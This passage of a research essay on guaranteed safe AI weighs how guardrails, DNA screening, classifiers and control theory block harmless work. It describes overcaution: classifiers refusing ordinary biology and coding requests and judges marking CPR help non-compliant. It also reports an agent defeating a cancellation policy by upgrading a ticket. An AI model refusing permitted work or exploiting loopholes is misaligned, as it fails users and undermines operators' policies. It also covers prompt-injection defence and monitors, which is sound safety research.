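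The size of SOTERIA's advantage is less certain. In five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini, this time with three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged a 50.8% success rate. AgentSpec, an existing rule monitor without verified plans, averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Much of the largest gain, 43.9 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, also came from planning. Without a guardrail, this model often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. SOTERIA's plan specified which change to make and when. An unverified plan might have produced some of the gain too, since such a plan alone raised completion by six points for both models tested on airline tasks.

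On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks unguarded but only eight with SOTERIA. He and colleagues count this as an improvement because eight of the 13 unguarded completions broke a rule. Whether it is an improvement depends on which rules were broken. The most common violations on Toolathlon were writing a file without first looking at the folder and failing to read the file back afterwards. Both checks are good habits, but skipping them often harms nobody. Giving no credit for a task completed with a violation assumes that every violation is serious enough to cancel the value of the work.

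Some of the Toolathlon rules are also crudely worded. One forbids deleting any file with a common data extension such as .csv or .json, so the laboratory agent could never delete its old tables. Another forbids any terminal command that contains both the letters "rm", the name of the usual deletion command, and an extension such as .csv. Taken literally, it would stop the agent from running a program called "reformat" on a .csv table. He and colleagues do not report how many of the blocked calls were harmless.

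Customer service is also unusually suited to the method. Companies had already written down what their staff may do, every action goes through a known tool, and the log records whatever the rules refer to. For each benchmark, He and colleagues spent a few hours checking, correcting and completing rules that a language model had drafted, and they made further corrections while auditing the results. So little work supports the hope that specifications are practical for many narrow uses, though not for rules about things no log records, such as which data someone will later need.

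SOTERIA cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much to run as the unguarded model on the customer-service tasks, because it makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where it makes one plan for the whole task, it cost less than the unguarded model.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, distinguishes the safety of single actions from the safety of whole tasks. Most existing systems check actions one by one, but people want the agent to complete the whole task correctly and safely.

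In one of SOTERIA's test cases, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. An unguarded agent upgraded the ticket to business class, which the airline lets customers cancel, and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, yet none of their 24 airline rules seems to forbid it. The rules allow a change of cabin, and they allow the agent to cancel a business-class ticket after looking up the reservation and checking for flown segments. The agent can therefore follow every rule and still defeat the purpose of the policy. To forbid the combination, someone would have to notice it and write another rule that still lets customers cancel if they upgrade in good faith and later fall ill.

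Dantas and colleagues list as one of the field's main findings that enforcement reduces safe success, but they rate the certainty of the evidence as "Very Low" because it comes from one study in one domain. Agents in that study rarely completed tasks safely with or without enforcement, and its figures do not show a reduction. Similarly, on a benchmark of web, phone and robot tasks included in the survey, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting all safety constraints, even though no checker was blocking its actions.

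Better recovery is one remedy, and another is to prevent the agent from proposing a forbidden action. Agent-C does this while the language model writes its tool call. A logic solver rules out continuations that would break a rule, so the model produces a permitted call instead. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's conformance on airline and retail tasks from 83.7% to 100%, while task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance rose from 77.4% to 100%. Like SOTERIA, Agent-C achieved these results in closed domains with explicit rules about the order of actions.

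CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), protects agents against hostile instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data. One language model turns the user's request into a program without seeing this data. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts information from the data for the program. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and blocks any tool call that would use a value in a way the security policy forbids.

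On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such defences, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Part of this loss is inherent in the design, because nobody can write the program for a request like "do whatever my manager's email asks" before reading the email. The policy covers only what data may influence and where it may go, so a harmful request from the user can still comply with it.

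### Letting a language model write the rules

A general-purpose assistant would need rules for far more domains than people can formalise by hand. Many companies already have written policies, which language models could translate into formal rules, but such translations are often well-formed and wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid 96.1% of the time but had the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but whenever a translation is wrong, a verifier can correctly prove that a plan meets a rule that nobody intended.

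Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, a language for stating who may do what in a computer system. Ordinary software rejects rules that contain syntax errors, contradict each other or have no effect. A second language model checks whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

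Mondl and colleagues tested the translator on a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle electronic medical records. Earlier researchers had encoded 23 of these rules by hand, and the translator covered more. Mondl and colleagues also added rules based on the earlier researchers' software, then applied the whole set to logs of past runs. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on how it had accessed the records. The rules also blocked every such run in a second set of tasks, which people had written to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy.

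Mondl and colleagues set out to measure how much of the policy the rules cover, and these figures do not show how much useful work the rules would allow. The rules might stop less useful work than the figures suggest, because the agents in the logs had never seen the rules and could not respond to a block. A live agent could learn to follow two of the rules that applied most often, which require it to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before changing a record. The figures are also no evidence that the rules are usable, since a single rule against changing any record would have blocked 100% of both groups. To measure usefulness, someone would have to let agents work under the rules and count the tasks they complete.

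Mondl and colleagues warn, based on their own field tests, that developers may switch off the protection entirely if the generated rules are too strict.

### A rule against explaining CPR

In open conversation, there is no log of tool calls to show whether an answer complies, and even advocates of guaranteed safe AI do not expect proofs. But developers publish guidelines for their chatbots, and researchers can test what happens when a judge applies these literally. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote test prompts for the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and collected answers from 16 models. Three language models then judged whether each answer complied.

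Under one OpenAI guideline, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm, state its lack of expertise, and give only "generic advice that is common knowledge or a general best practice". In one test, a user writes that a friend has swallowed water and is lying unconscious beside a pool. An ambulance is on its way, but nobody there knows CPR, and the user asks for detailed instructions on chest compressions and rescue breaths. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all explained what to do. All three judges marked all three answers as non-compliant because the instructions were too detailed and the disclaimers too weak.

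Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that most models scored poorly on this guideline because they were trying to prevent the harm. A gatekeeper enforcing these verdicts would have withheld the instructions while the friend lay unconscious. The guideline's wording causes this wrongful block. An exception for emergencies would remove it, but the guideline's writers would then have to say what counts as an emergency and which detailed instructions are safe for an untrained person to follow.

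People had trouble applying the guidelines too. Ahmed and colleagues asked three people to judge 60 answers against OpenAI's guidelines. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 for the three pairs. It tends to be low when most answers fall into one category, as they did here, so these figures exaggerate the disagreement. Still, a verifier needs one definite meaning for each rule, and whoever chooses that meaning will overrule some reasonable readers.

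Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, treats a failed task as better than a broken rule. This is usually sensible for an airline refund, because a customer whose request fails can still speak to a human agent, but the person beside the pool may have no time to ask anyone else.

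## Scientific agents and the screening of DNA synthesis

Customer-service agents could follow formal rules because airlines and shops had already decided what their staff may do. Nobody can list every permitted action in advance for research, since an experiment is worth running mainly when its result is unknown. A specification can still permit an experiment if every possible result is harmless. For example, an agent that measures the melting points of tiny samples of new dyes in a sealed instrument can't predict the readings, but its designers may be able to show that the test is harmless whatever the reading. It is harder to write a specification when the experiment is meant to find out whether something is harmful, as when researchers weaken a virus for a vaccine and need to learn whether it still causes disease.

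Even a known result can serve both medicine and harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, for which scientists must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Whether such work is harmless depends on how people later use it, which a checker cannot determine from the work itself.

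DNA synthesis raises both problems at a single step that a gatekeeper can watch. A customer or an AI agent submits a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the gatekeeper sees the whole sequence before a machine makes the molecule. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have suggested three rules for the gatekeeper.

### Three rules for a synthesis machine

In a reply to Hatfield-Dodds's talk, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained that a biosafety board could approve a list of safe DNA sequences, and the gatekeeper would only have to stop a rogue AI from making anything else. The verifier would then just compare two strings of letters, which requires no knowledge of biology, though the board would need a great deal. Harm can still occur if the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, or if someone misuses an approved one or tampers with the machine.

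Under this rule, the people wrongly blocked are those who design new molecules. There are about 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 300 letters, so any list leaves out almost all of them, including almost every new design. A hospital that reorders the material for a standard test loses nothing. But suppose a researcher improves an enzyme in ten one-week rounds, basing each design on the previous results. If the board takes two weeks to approve each design, the project takes 30 weeks instead of ten. An AI agent that could propose a thousand designs a day would lose far more.

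Ammann proposes a rule based on what a sequence can do. A virus must enter human cells to infect people, so the machine would refuse sequences whose proteins might enable entry. A new sequence could pass without a board's approval if the verifier proved that its proteins cannot enable entry.

The rule would wrongly block some people who develop treatments that have to enter cells, and Ammann acknowledges that it would exclude some helpful gene therapies. It also covers only one kind of harm. Some toxins act without entering a cell, and a crop disease can cause a famine without infecting people, so designers would need other rules for those harms.

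Ammann would later narrow the rule, because many useful drugs also bind to proteins on the surface of cells. Scientists would look for an antibody against each potential threat, and the machine would refuse only sequences for which they found none. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring system would look for the threats in the environment. This would permit much more research, but safety would depend on detecting an outbreak and treating people in time. The world model would have to include hospitals and their supplies as well as proteins. Ammann says the scheme is beyond current capabilities.

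Dalrymple and colleagues instead suggest that an AI system verify that the risk of harmful applications of each sequence stays below "a conservatively specified bound". Their specification requires the synthesis machine to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxic substances and to accept sequences that could benefit human health. A vaccine developer may need part of a pathogen's genome. That sequence fits both descriptions, so whether the machine accepts it has to depend on the numerical bound.

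This rule is most likely to wrongly block people who study dangerous diseases, because their harmless orders look most like harmful ones. A harmful order can still pass if its estimated risk is below the limit, whether or not the estimate is right.

The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe relates molecular structure to disease, so it could show what a sequence does in the body. But the risk of harmful use also depends on who receives the sequence. Suppose one in a million buyers of a certain sequence would misuse it, and the limit on the risk of misuse is one in ten million. The machine would have to refuse every buyer, including the harmless ones. If checks on buyers showed that the risk from established vaccine laboratories is one in 100 million, those laboratories could order the sequence under the same limit.

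### Whether anyone has to predict virulence

Dickson objects that nobody can work out from a genome how much harm a new virus would do. A precise prediction would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was about the most that was possible at the time. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

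Ammann replies that a guarantee needs a bound, not a precise forecast. Predicting how often a patient will cough would take an impossible amount of data, but modellers don't need that prediction to show that a virus cannot infect anyone. They could pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the two could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover only a tiny patch of the cell's surface.

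Guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect someone does not require simulating the whole body. If every infection requires entry into a cell, a proof that the virus cannot enter rules out infection, so there is no need to model what would happen after entry. This is a sound overapproximation because it treats every virus that might enter a cell as dangerous.

The rule may still permit little. Suppose a virus codes for 20 proteins and human cells have 5,000 kinds of protein on their surface, which makes 100,000 pairs. If the model fails to rule out entry for one harmless pair in 10,000, and these failures are independent, only about one harmless virus in 22,000 passes. For 90% of harmless viruses to pass, the model can fail on no more than about one pair in a million. Designers could make the model less cautious, but then one mistake about the pair that allows entry could let a dangerous virus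 through.

Viruses also mutate as they reproduce, so a proof about the ordered sequence does not cover its descendants unless the world model includes their possible mutations. Each mutation adds more pairs to check. Ammann has shown that the problem is smaller than Dickson thought, but nobody has yet shown that a model of protein interactions can be both sound and precise enough to be useful.

### What screening companies do now

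Current screening looks for known hazards and lets other sequences through, which reverses the default of Omohundro's list. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes the protocol of a consortium that includes roughly 80% of the industry. Members compare each order with databases of known sequences. If the closest match belongs to a harmful pathogen, specialists review the order.

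Comparing designs with known hazards restricts new research much less than an approved list does, because most new designs resemble nothing dangerous. It also requires less knowledge than a proof about cell entry, since someone only has to know which existing organisms are harmful. However, it gives no guarantee about unknown hazards.

*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test of screening tools. The US standards agency NIST sent the tools' developers a set of sequences without saying which ones it had classed as "sequences of concern". Every tool flagged more than 95% of the sequences of concern (its sensitivity) and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly (its accuracy).

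Accuracy counts both wrongful flags and missed hazards as errors. If half of the sequences in a test are harmless, a screening tool with 97% accuracy could still wrongly flag up to 6% of the harmless ones. The share of harmless sequences wrongly flagged could be lower among real orders, because test sets may contain more difficult cases than a company usually receives.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when dangerous orders are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is dangerous and a tool wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then see about 100 harmless orders for each dangerous one. They can still approve a flagged order after asking the customer about it, so how much research the tool obstructs depends on how long reviews take and how many harmless orders reviewers refuse. Testing the software does not measure either of these.

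Laird and colleagues found that some disagreements came from different definitions of a sequence of concern. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, considers the definitions in US government guidance from 2023 and 2024 good enough for measuring a company's baseline screening, but wants the government to support measurable standards for the other parts of the process. NIST has run monthly baseline tests since August 2025 with three organisations that develop or assess screening tools.

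The quality of screening tools also doesn't determine who has to use them. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, the US government made its voluntary guidance a condition of funding, but a new executive order revoked this requirement in mid-2025.

### Blocking questions about biology

AI developers face a similar choice earlier in the process, when a researcher asks a model for help. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately conservative safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests and answers on restricted topics. When a classifier flags one, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology.

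Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all topics, so it is a poor measure of how often the safeguards interrupt biologists. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the safeguards triggered in all of those and no others, the average would be 3%.

Rob Patro, a genomics researcher, ran into these safeguards on the day of the release. He maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates gene activity from RNA sequencing data. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) recounts how he asked Fable to plan a rewrite of salmon from the programming language C++ into Rust. The system immediately rejected the request on safety grounds and offered to send it to the older model Opus 4.8. The block kept him from using a better model, but he later completed the Rust version of salmon. He had already rewritten several other programs,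 mostly with the help of Opus models.

The request was probably blocked because its description mentioned biology. A specification about effects would have treated it differently. Dalrymple and colleagues use a very similar task, translating code from C to Rust, as an example of guaranteed safe AI. Their specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to avoid certain kinds of security flaw. Neither condition depends on what kind of data the program analyses.

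In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the kinds of request stayed the same and the new classifier still caught everything Anthropic wanted to block, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks was unnecessary by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't report how often the classifier misses harmful requests. The figures therefore don't show how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

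They also leave out some blocks of harmless requests. Anthropic still deliberately restricts virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same request can come from someone developing a medicine or a weapon. When a vaccine researcher asks a harmless question about a virus, the block counts as correct under Anthropic's rules, although it prevents no harm. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic, and because waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

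### Access that varies with the user

The classifier receives only the text, which gives little evidence about whether a question comes from a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic now also uses information about the user, so the strictness of the rule varies from user to user. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, presents one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

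Vetting applicants can reduce wrongful blocks while letting through less harm than loosening the rule for everyone. Suppose 10,000 people want unrestricted help with biology and ten of them intend harm. If vetting admits 6,000 of the 9,990 harmless applicants and one of the ten who intend harm, the share of harmless applicants excluded is about 40%, compared with 100% if everyone is blocked. A lottery for the same number of places would admit about six of the ten who intend harm.

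Researchers without approval are still wrongly blocked, such as a student without an institution or a small laboratory that cannot manage the application. OpenAI also offers less restricted services, but only to selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among its considerations, and says that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but limited those in biology and chemistry to the company's less capable Opus-class models.

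None of this is a formal guarantee. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples, and no verifier has used a world model to prove that their errors stay below a limit. Vetting provides evidence about an organisation, but its members may still do harm.

Scientific expertise is also weak evidence of good intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and notes that no law required Anthropic to act. The research could have supported weapons, but that does not establish that the scientists wanted to make any, so some of the five blocks may have been wrongful.

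### Which research a specification can cover

A specification seems practical for research that could cause harm only through something a gatekeeper can check. Examples include rewriting scientific software and, if the findings themselves are not hazardous, analysing existing data in a closed folder. Physical experiments can also qualify. An agent might vary the temperature, timing and concentrations in a reaction between well-understood substances, within limits that instruments measure. It could make real discoveries without ordering a new molecule. Even Omohundro's list would interfere little with an agent that uses the same approved DNA in thousands of experiments.

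Current methods can screen new enzymes, drugs and gene therapies for known hazards and estimate some risks, but they cannot prove that a new molecule is harmless. A strict gatekeeper would therefore send almost every new design to a person for review. That may be acceptable when a laboratory tests a few designs a month, but not when an agent tests hundreds a day.

Specifications seem least practical where the research question is how dangerous something is, or where the findings alone would help someone cause harm. Much of virology and toxicology falls into this group, as does climate intervention, for which Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs verifiably safe measures. The verifier would need a sound model of how the whole climate responds to an untried intervention, and researchers could test that model at full scale only on Earth itself.

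## Permitting more without weakening the guarantee

A gatekeeper may block a harmless action only because its designers chose a cruder test than their rule and world model required. A finer test avoids these blocks without allowing more harm. SOTERIA's monitor makes a block less disruptive by giving the agent instructions for recovering from it. Control engineers have long worked on making blocks less frequent.

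### The least restrictive supervisor

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisors for factories, communication networks and other systems in which one event follows another. A supervisor watches the events and can prevent some, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as a breakdown. Preventing everything it can would often satisfy a safety rule trivially, as Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) point out in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, so the goal is to find the supervisor that permits the most while still satisfying the rule. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, reduced this problem to finding the largest set of behaviours that obeys the rule and that a supervisor can enforce.

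A five-state example shows how this works. Suppose the laboratory stores its measurements on a main disk, in an archive, or on a scratch disk for temporary files. On some nights a cleaning program wipes the scratch disk, and the supervisor cannot stop it.

| Where the measurements are | What the agent can do | What the cleaning does |
|---|---|---|
| Main disk only | Copy them to the scratch disk, move them to the archive, or delete them | Nothing |
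| Main and scratch disks | Delete either copy | Leaves only the main copy |
| Scratch disk only | Copy them back to the main disk | Destroys them |
| Archive only | Move them back to the main disk | Nothing |
| Nowhere (lost) | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule forbids the last state. Working backwards, the designers find that the cleaning leads to that state from "scratch disk only", so the supervisor has to keep the agent out of "scratch disk only" as well. No uncontrollable event leads to "scratch disk only", so the search ends. The supervisor blocks two actions: deleting the main copy when it is the only one, and deleting it when the other copy is on the scratch disk. It permits the other four actions available in the three remaining states.

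A cruder rule, "never remove the measurements from the main disk", would be just as safe but would also forbid archiving them. A checker that looked only one step ahead would permit the second deletion, and the measurements might disappear that night.

For a given model and rule, there is only one largest safe set of permitted courses of events. Suppose two supervisors both satisfy the rule, and each permits something the other forbids. Any course of events that either one permits stays within the rule whatever uncontrollable event comes next, so the two sets combined are also safe. Combining all such sets gives the largest one.

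Once designers have found this set, any wrongful blocks that remain come from the rule or the model, not from enforcement. If the rule forbids harmless work, the designers have to revise the rule.

The theory can also require that the agent always be able to finish its task, which prevents one form of paralysis. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, give the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. One door cannot be locked, but the supervisor can lock any of the others. It must keep the animals in separate rooms and ensure that they can always return to where they started. The least restrictive solution lets whichever animal leaves first explore while the other stays locked in, and it keeps the mouse out of rooms it could not return from.

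The largest set is sometimes empty. For example, if the cleaning also wiped the main disk, no supervisor could guarantee the safety of measurements stored there, because the cleaning might happen before the agent had archived them.

### Learning under a permissive filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a filter need not limit what an agent eventually achieves, even if it keeps overriding actions while the agent learns. Their ideal filter replaces an action only if the action would take the system outside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The agent can treat the filter as part of its environment. Every safe policy remains available in that environment, including the best one, so a learning method that would normally find the best policy can still find it.

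The theorem assumes a perfect filter, an environment whose behaviour does not change, and a safe starting point. It compares the agent with the best policy that obeys the rule, so it does not measure how much useful work the rule excludes.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. One relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than the two methods without a filter. The other used simulation to check whether the car could still stop after the proposed action, and had no violations in five training runs on each task. With either filter, the agents ended up performing at least as well as those trained without one.

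Finding the least restrictive supervisor is much harder for larger systems. Wonham and colleagues note that ten machines with five states each have almost 10 million joint states. If the supervisor cannot see every event, there may be no single least restrictive supervisor. Suppose a file has two copies, two agents can each delete a different one, and the supervisor cannot see deletions. It can safely permit either agent to delete its copy, but not both, and neither choice permits everything the other does. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that the general problem is computationally intractable when the supervisor observes the system imperfectly. An open-ended agent's supervisor has this limitation because it sees very little of what people do with the agent's work.

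### A backup controller that can still take over

The supervisor in the disk example can only prevent actions. It could permit more of them if it could also step in later. For example, if the laboratory knew when the cleaning ran and had a program that reliably copied the measurements back an hour beforehand, the agent could safely delete the main copy in the morning.

The simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, uses this principle. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its traditional form. An advanced controller, which may contain bugs or unverified machine learning, normally runs the system. A certified backup controller can keep the system safe, and a certified decision module switches between them. In the aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according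 to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The advanced controller may do anything from which the backup can still reach a safe state. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at v metres per second. The backup can brake at 8 m/s², and the decision module checks the car every 0.1 seconds. If the car holds its speed until the next check, it travels 0.1v metres and then needs v²/(2 × 8) metres to stop. The advanced controller can therefore keep its speed for another step if the gap is at least

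0.1v + v²/16.

This gives 27 m at 20 m/s, 7.3 m at 10 m/s and about 2.1 m at 5 m/s. To accelerate, the controller needs slightly more room, because the car will be going faster when the backup takes over.

A rule that always requires a gap of 27 m is equally safe at speeds up to 20 m/s, but it forbids far more. A car that obeyed it could not join a queue at a traffic light or park in front of a wall. At 30 m/s, when the car needs 59 m, the rule would permit a crash. Designers can avoid both errors by calculating the gap from the speed.

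The result still depends on the world model. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 52 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the model wrongly represents the road as dry, the backup takes over too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Designers who don't know the state of the road have to require 52 m everywhere to keep their guarantee. With a sensor that reliably detects a dry road, they can safely reduce the required distance to 27 m there.

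*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to certify a backup controller in advance, which can be difficult. The advanced controller proposes the next command, and the backup extends it into a plan meant to end safely, for example with a car at the roadside or a drone on the ground. The decision module checks the whole plan and stores it if it passes. If the next plan fails, or if checking it takes too long, the module carries out the stored plan. If the system starts with a safe plan and the checks are correct, it stays safe even when both controllers are faulty.

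Mehmood and colleagues also prove that a well-built system does not intervene needlessly, a result they call transparency. The advanced controller stays in charge at every step if three conditions hold: its commands always leave a way to reach safety, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. In one test, neural networks steering simulated F-16s caused a collision without the module. With it, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

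### Recovery for language-model agents

Guardrails for language-model agents usually just refuse to carry out risky actions. Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) that refusing to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle can cause a crash. They trained a small language model to detect actions that would make a later failure unavoidable and to choose a safer action instead.

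In simulated driving, they compared it with a guardrail that predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure and, if so, stopped the simulation. Agents with that guardrail completed no more trips successfully than agents without one. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little because the guardrail, like the disk checker that looked only one step ahead, often detected danger too late.

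The new guardrail did better but provided no formal guarantee. When it did all the driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trips and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 85.2%. Pandya and colleagues found that their guardrail overestimated its ability to recover. This error is dangerous in a simplex design because the decision module then hands over control too late.

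### Permissions that expire

The short deployments that Ammann favours can also reduce wrongful blocks. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a shorter period is easier to verify, and uncertainty in a world model often grows with time.

Suppose a warehouse robot may drift from its planned path by up to 1 cm per second, and the aisle leaves a metre of clearance on each side. A proof covering ten minutes has to allow for 6 m of drift, so it fails. A proof covering one minute allows for only 60 cm and can succeed. If the robot measures its position and returns to its path before each new proof, it can work all day.

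Each proof must also show that the robot will end the minute in a state from which it can stop safely. Otherwise, a verifier could approve a minute of driving that ends with the car travelling at 20 m/s, five metres from a wall.

Dividing the work into short periods doesn't by itself reduce the risk that the model is wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. If ε is one in 10,000, the bound is 99% for 100 steps and 37% for 10,000 steps. A hundred periods of 100 steps give the same 37%, unless the designers learn something between periods that makes the model more reliable.

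### Ranked rules and a smaller core

Rules can also conflict, leaving no action that satisfies all of them. If a cyclist falls in front of a car that cannot stop in time, the rule against hitting people may require the car to cross a solid line, which another rule forbids. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a rulebook, or ranked set of rules, for self-driving cars. If avoiding people ranks above staying in lane, the car may cross the line to avoid the cyclist. The ranking weakens the lane rule in such cases but preserves the guarantee about hitting people.

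The same proposal adds a smaller core specification for situations the designers didn't plan for. In ordinary conditions, the rulebook may rely on visible lane markings and a detailed model of traffic. If snow covers the markings, a monitor detects that these assumptions no longer hold, and a backup system takes over. Its core specification might use a world model that assumes much less and require only that the car slow down and stop without hitting anything. The main specification then doesn't have to impose the caution needed for snow when the road is clear.

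The core still needs some assumptions about other people. An oncoming driver can always swerve into a car's path, so a rule against every possible collision would keep the car off the road. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* recommends *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of formal driving rules that instead require the car not to cause accidents. These rules permit ordinary driving, but the guarantee depends on other road users behaving lawfully, and passengers can still be hurt when someone doesn't.

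For a general-purpose assistant, a ranking could put preventing imminent death above keeping medical advice generic, which would permit the CPR instructions. As with an explicit exception, someone would still have to define an emergency.

### Which open-ended actions have a way back

These methods work only if there is a safe state to return to, harm can be detected while returning is still possible, and a model can predict the consequences of an action. Open-ended tasks include many actions that meet these conditions and some that do not.

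| Action | Way back | When harm shows | What the model has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a file | Restore the earlier version | Usually before anyone relies on the draft | File versions and who can read them |
| Running code in a sandbox | Discard the sandbox | Harm to files inside it does not matter | What can cross the sandbox's boundary |
| Sending an email | Little after delivery | Often after the reader has acted | What the reader knows and does |
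| Publishing a result | Correct or retract it, though copies remain | Sometimes years later | Everyone who might use the result |
| Advising a patient | Correct the advice, if the patient has not yet acted | Sometimes too late for treatment | The patient's body and behaviour |

It is easy to let an agent write almost anything in a draft because the old version remains available. A sandbox is a closed environment where programs run without access to anything outside. A research agent can try thousands of risky programs there if the boundary is sound and the designers limit its computing power. The gatekeeper can then save its strictest checks for whatever leaves the sandbox. If an agent runs 1,000 analyses a day and sends out five results, only those five need the strictest checks.

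Sandboxing a program doesn't make its output harmless. The program may run safely in the sandbox and still print instructions for making a toxin, and discarding the sandbox doesn't help once a person has read them.

Designers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. Instead of deleting files, the laboratory agent could move them to a holding folder for a year. The supervisor could then permit many deletions that it now blocks, as long as people discover within the year which files they need. However, the files would still take up space, and the deletions were meant to free two terabytes for the next run. Moving the files to cheaper storage would reduce the expense of keeping them but not eliminate it.

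Delaying an email for ten minutes similarly gives a person or a program time to notice a wrong address, but not enough time to notice a mistaken claim that a thermometer has been drifting. If the email persuades the chemist to discard good data, a holding folder for discarded data would limit the harm more than the delay would. Reversibility therefore depends partly on what other people can undo, which the agent's designers may not control.

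Publication is harder to reverse. If a paper contains an arithmetic error, a correction may reach most readers before they rely on it, but retracting a paper that describes how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't remove the copies people have already saved. A supervisor that cannot distinguish these cases has to treat both as irreversible, so it would send even harmless results to a person for review.

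Medical advice may have no safe default, since silence can harm a patient with chest pain. A supervisor could use a referral to emergency services as its backup action, although this would help only if the patient followed it.

Pandya and colleagues tested a similar situation in which an AI advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. The guardrail received the correct steering action and only had to phrase it so that the driver would follow it. Its interventions reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the failure rate fell much less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, even though the guardrail learned to stress the danger and write its advice in capital letters.

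In medicine, nobody can give the guardrail the correct action for every patient in advance. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs simulators that reliably show which outcomes are safe, and that many uses of AI agents lack such simulators. A backup that works by talking to a patient has to influence the patient's decisions, so its advice needs a specification for safe persuasion too.

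## Revising a specification step by step

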